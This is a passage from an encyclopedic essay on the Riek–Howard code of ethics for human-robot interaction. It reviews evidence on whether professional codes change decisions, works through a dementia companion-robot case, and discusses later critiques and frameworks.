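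Winfield's own list of principles is a further sign that the code was little known. The 2019 version runs in order of publication from Asimov's laws to Australia's draft AI principles of that April, and leaves out the Riek–Howard code. It has nothing between the British principles of 2010 and the Asilomar AI principles of January 2017, a gap the 2014 code would have filled. Winfield invited readers to tell him about any "prominent" principles he had missed. But he also left out the Charter on Robotics, which he had praised in print two years earlier, so the omission doesn't prove that he had never heard of the code.

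## Whether the profession needs a code, and how scholars have criticised and extended this one

Few scholars seem to have criticised the Riek–Howard code in detail. Most objections are to codes of ethics in general. One experiment found that the computing profession's code made no measurable difference to what software developers said they would do. Researchers who want more from HRI ethics than a code have mostly proposed other methods and mention Riek and Howard briefly or not at all.

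### The dispute over codes

Riek and Howard argued that a code would reach practitioners whom research review misses and would make ethics a routine part of their work. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, summarise further arguments for codes from business ethics. A code can help managers work out what they consider ethical, and it lets employees think about a problem before they face it. It also gives an employee a reason to refuse. An engineer whose manager wants a companion robot to secretly record families could point to the code instead of relying on her own conscience, although this would help her more if her employer had accepted the code.

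McNamara and colleagues also report a less flattering explanation, that organisations like codes because codes make them look ethical. De Pagter collects similar complaints about the role of ethics in technology policy, including from critics who have called robot and AI ethics "toothless" and warned that its principles can turn into platitudes. De Pagter doesn't direct these complaints at the Riek–Howard code, but the charge of vagueness fits the code's phrase "reasonable design objectives".

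Enforcement is a harder problem. A doctor who breaks her profession's rules can lose her licence, but nobody needs a licence to design or sell a social robot. A code for HRI therefore depends on goodwill, employers, or an association willing to discipline its members. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) adds that engineers get no systematic education in ethics and that their organisations don't give them the power to raise concerns. Such an engineer could agree with all fifteen principles and still be unable to follow them.

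Some decisions are also outside a practitioner's control. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of whether a company should develop a particular piece of software, which it treats as a question of business ethics. A care home's decision to buy companion robots so that it can employ fewer staff would be another example. The summary argues that codes of conduct are not enough to guide software engineers, and proposes an approach based on ethical deliberation.

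Another objection is that HRI practitioners already have general codes to follow. The computing society ACM adopted one in 1972 and revised it in 2018. Ribeiro and Varajão (2022), in *Ethical Standards for Information Systems Professionals*, looked at how several organisations' codes had changed over 30 years and concluded that the information systems profession still needed a single unified code. By that reasoning, a separate code for HRI would make things worse.

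The best argument for a separate code is that it can be specific. A code for all of computing is unlikely to specify when a robot's hidden operator should reveal herself, or how to take a robot away from a child who has grown attached to it. But the list of principles leaves out much of Riek and Howard's most specific advice, which weakens this argument.

### Whether codes change decisions

McNamara and colleagues tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They asked participants to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer, and randomly assigned them to two groups. They told the control group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

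Everyone then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, in each of 11 scenarios. Seven came from dilemmas that people had posted on a software engineering forum, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The researchers adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students. One of these resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran in a cleaner mode when their software detected an emissions inspection.

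The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. On one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the control group. That difference would matter if it were real, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance once the researchers corrected for running so many tests. The researchers measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

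The control group had just read that their company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general ethical reminder. It suggests that the text of a code adds little to such a reminder, but it does not show whether a code is better than no reminder at all.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* interprets the result more strongly, as showing that codes have almost no effect and do not change professionals' behaviour. Murphy-Hill was more careful, saying that the team was "unable to find any effect" on decisions, though he still thought that keeping a code up to date was admirable (NC State, 2018).

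Earlier research in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes the sceptical view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, and says that several other studies support this view.

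No later experiment seems to have tested a code on developers in the same way, but there is some evidence on alternatives. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied development projects that used RESOLVEDD, a decision-making method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they were required to use the method. Requiring a procedure may therefore influence developers more than having them read a code, although the two studies measured different things.

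Knowing about real cases may also help. None of the 19 students in the ACM experiment who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more likely to be willing. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow such news may simply be more cautious. But the finding is consistent with researchers' habit of repeating the concrete examples in Riek and Howard's paper.

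It's unclear how far these results apply to HRI. Designing a robot takes a team many months, and a principle that has no effect on a quick choice between two options might still matter in a design review. The experiment also left out marketers and product managers, whom Riek and Howard wanted to reach. On the other hand, the ACM code was backed by a large association, and only 39 of the 105 professionals knew beforehand that it existed. An association's endorsement might therefore not be enough to get many people to read the Riek–Howard code.

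*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an industry study separate from the IEEE guidance with a similar name, found that developers considered ethics important in principle but detached from their work. They ignored the social and emotional effects of their systems, which are among the Riek–Howard code's main concerns. This suggests that practitioners need reminding of these effects. But the study also found that regulation forced developers to take ethical issues into account, which a voluntary code can't do.

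Riek and Howard also wanted attention to ethics to begin with practitioners, but a study of software developers gives a reason to worry about that approach. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 files in which developers set rules for AI coding agents. They found that the ethical content mainly concerned developers, maintainers and others involved in making the software. Public ethics frameworks, by contrast, are meant to protect society and end users. If robot makers behave similarly, the rules they write for themselves may include little about the people who live with their robots.

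### A companion robot for a person with dementia

Suppose a care home gives a companion robot to a woman with dementia. She talks to it every day and becomes attached. The attachment helps her, because she is calmer and eats better when the robot is there. At least four of the code's principles apply, and they conflict in this case.

The code says practitioners should always respect people's emotional needs, which is a reason to encourage the bond. It also says designers should carefully consider people's tendency to form attachments, but it doesn't say what they should conclude. A designer could make the robot less lovable to protect the woman from a later loss, but she would then benefit less from it now.

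Privacy is harder. To be good company, the robot has to remember what she says, and the nurses will want to know if she tells it she is in pain. But she may also tell it things she would never tell her daughter.

Riek and Howard thought it reasonable to expect nursing home patients or their legal guardians to give consent. A daughter acting as her mother's guardian could sign a form, but she may also want to read the robot's reports, so her interests are not quite the same as her mother's. The mother may also forget that the robot is recording her. Reminding her every morning would respect her right to informed consent, but it might frighten her and so go against her emotional needs.

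Read literally, the code puts emotional needs first in these conflicts, because it lets "reasonable design objectives" limit privacy and consent but not emotional needs. A manufacturer whose objective is a strong therapeutic bond could therefore justify storing every conversation. The code gives no guidance on whether residents should influence that objective, or on how much therapeutic benefit would justify a given loss of privacy. For example, a robot that deleted its recordings each night might work slightly less well, and the code provides no way to decide whether that would be the more reasonable design.

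The prime directive helps a little. A human companion would remember the woman's stories and tell a nurse about her pain, but would not normally send recordings to a company. A designer could reasonably hold the robot to the same standard. Still, none of the fifteen principles explicitly requires a plan for what to do if the care home stops paying for the robot.

Supporters can reply that no list of principles could settle a case like this, and that a code is meant to prompt judgement. Riek and Howard asked for "explicit consideration of ethics". A team that went through the code before building the robot would have to discuss memory, guardians and attachment, and might find a compromise, such as storing short notes on the robot itself.

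This reply is a good answer to the complaint that the principles conflict, because principles in medicine conflict too and doctors still find them useful. It is a weaker defence of "reasonable design objectives", since a company can use that phrase to avoid reopening a decision it has already made. The reply also assumes that reading a code prompts judgement, and the ACM experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

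### Groups, and who gets to decide

The woman with dementia shares the care home with other people. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz's paper for the field's 2017 conference, describes a robot attendant in the common area of a senior centre. One resident confides in it at length, and the staff notice the resident's mood has improved. But the staff also rely on the robot to report signs of illness and enforce the centre's rules, and other residents want more time with it. Then the first resident asks the robot to keep a health matter secret from family and doctors.

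Arnold and Scheutz expect a negotiation that may not fully protect anyone's interests. They suggest that it may be better for the robot to state the limits of its confidentiality, even if this disappoints the resident. The Riek–Howard code has no principle on sharing a robot among several people, and its privacy principle refers to "the human" in the singular.

Arnold and Scheutz want HRI researchers to study groups like this, as well as the interests behind an apparently private conversation, such as those of the relatives or medical provider who bought the robot. They also want more research on touch and physical presence. In another of their scenarios, a home robot plays its manufacturer's jingle when someone touches it and looks happy, and they ask when engagement becomes manipulation. They call for studies that last longer than the typical lab visit and measure how people afterwards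 treat each other as well as the robot. To avoid endangering vulnerable people, they would test the key parts of an interaction on other participants first.

Their paper mentions the call for a code in half a sentence, with a numbered reference that is probably to Riek and Howard. They do not discuss any of the code's principles. But their research could make the code more useful, because a designer who has to "carefully consider" attachment needs to know which features of a robot cause it and when it does harm.

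Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, is more concerned with who gets to decide. He imagines Mia, an alcoholic recovering at home from a broken pelvis and arm with the help of a care robot. She keeps asking it for more alcohol until it refuses, for her own safety. Millar thinks a designer would see the refusal as a sensible safety feature, while Mia would see a machine overruling a choice she would be free to make if she could walk to the kitchen.

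He compares such designs to the paternalism that medicine has rejected, in which doctors made ethical choices on their patients' behalf. He accepts some paternalism, since a nurse can make many small decisions once a patient has agreed to a course of treatment, but he thinks users will expect a say in hard cases. He cites an Open Roboethics initiative poll about a self-driving car that must either hit a child or hit a wall and kill its passenger. 77% of participants said engineers lacked the moral authority to decide what the car should do.

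Millar therefore proposes a tool to help designers evaluate particular features. He wants the scrutiny to be proportional to the possible harm, and wants designers to consider everyone whose moral situation the technology changes. For a heart implant, that includes the patient, their partner and their doctor.

Millar lists the Riek–Howard code among his references, but this alone does not show that he endorsed it. He draws his argument about paternalism from bioethics and the philosophy of technology. The argument also exposes a gap in the code. Riek and Howard ask practitioners to respect both autonomy and human frailty. These conflict in Mia's case, and the code does not establish whether she or the designer should decide.

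A tool could help a design team notice this conflict but might not give them the power to act on it. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) argues that the usual approach of giving technologists ethics tools does not address weak support from their organisations, differences in social power, or business priorities. The same objection applies to codes of ethics.

### Four ways to bring ethics into research

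De Pagter asks how researchers could use the broad principles that had become common in EU policy. He does not want HRI researchers to leave ethics to policymakers, and he proposes four complementary approaches.

One is ethical assessment, in which researchers identify problems and apply principles, guidelines or standards, often with the help of a review committee. He cites the Riek–Howard code here, in a single sentence that also cites Wullenkord and Eyssel's review, as an example of attempts to define the main ethical issues in HRI and draw up codes. He doesn't name Riek or Howard in the sentence or assess their principles.

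His other approaches go further than a code for practitioners. One is to build robots that follow moral norms themselves, which the code does not cover, and to study how people judge the robots' behaviour. Another is to build values into the design process, for example through participatory design, in which a robot's future users help to design it. The third is to study the whole system around a robot, such as a health service, with more qualitative research in real settings.

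For the woman with dementia, an assessment might show that her robot records too much, and participatory design might give her and her family some influence over what it stores. Probably only researchers studying the wider system would ask why she has a robot to talk to and so few people. De Pagter admits that HRI, as an empirical and applied field, is generally not suited to such large questions. He also wants researchers to turn broad values into testable rules, which nobody seems to have done with the Riek–Howard code.

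### Race, power and participation

The code's final principle, against racist, sexist and ableist designs, mainly concerns the finished robot. A robot that often failed to notice people with darker skin would arguably violate this principle, but the code does not call for tests of this.

De Pagter cites two later articles on the need for autonomous systems to recognise the needs of minorities: a 2018 article by Ayanna Howard (not the Howard who co-wrote the code) and Jason Borenstein on bias and social inequity in robots, and a 2020 article by Howard and Kennedy, "Robots are not immune to bias and injustice". Their subject overlaps with the code's, but that does not show that the code influenced them.

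Two later frameworks address power and fairness more explicitly. Katie Winkle and colleagues published *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction* in 2023, with a subtitle about "disentangling power, principles and practice". Zhu, Wen and Williams followed in 2024 with *Robots for Social Justice*, which they present as a step towards more equitable HRI practice. In *Introduction to Human-Robot Interaction*, Williams (2024) describes building both frameworks into a course for engineering students at the Colorado School of Mines, but does not cite the Riek–Howard code.

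His students begin by interviewing someone in an industry relevant to social robots about the needs they face. For each need they identify, the students must give a reason for prioritising it and cite the interview or the research literature. They then write down what they want to achieve, reflect on it using principles from the Engineering for Social Justice framework, and can revise it before they design anything.

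The Riek–Howard code starts with a robot project already under way, and its principles give the people who will live with the robot little role beyond consenting to it and switching it off. Williams wants engineers to consider ethics earlier, starting from the genuine needs of a community, which could lead them to build a different robot. In the dementia example, designers would ask the residents what they wanted before deciding to build a companion robot.

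However, the result depends on whom the designers ask. One group of students in Williams's course interviewed an elementary school teacher and designed a robot to help settle conflicts between pupils. They thought it would free the teacher for other work and children might be more willing to listen to a robot. They then tested how humorous or assertive language affected the robot's perceived authority. The interview gave them the teacher's view of the problem, but the children whose behaviour the robot was supposed to change might have described it differently.
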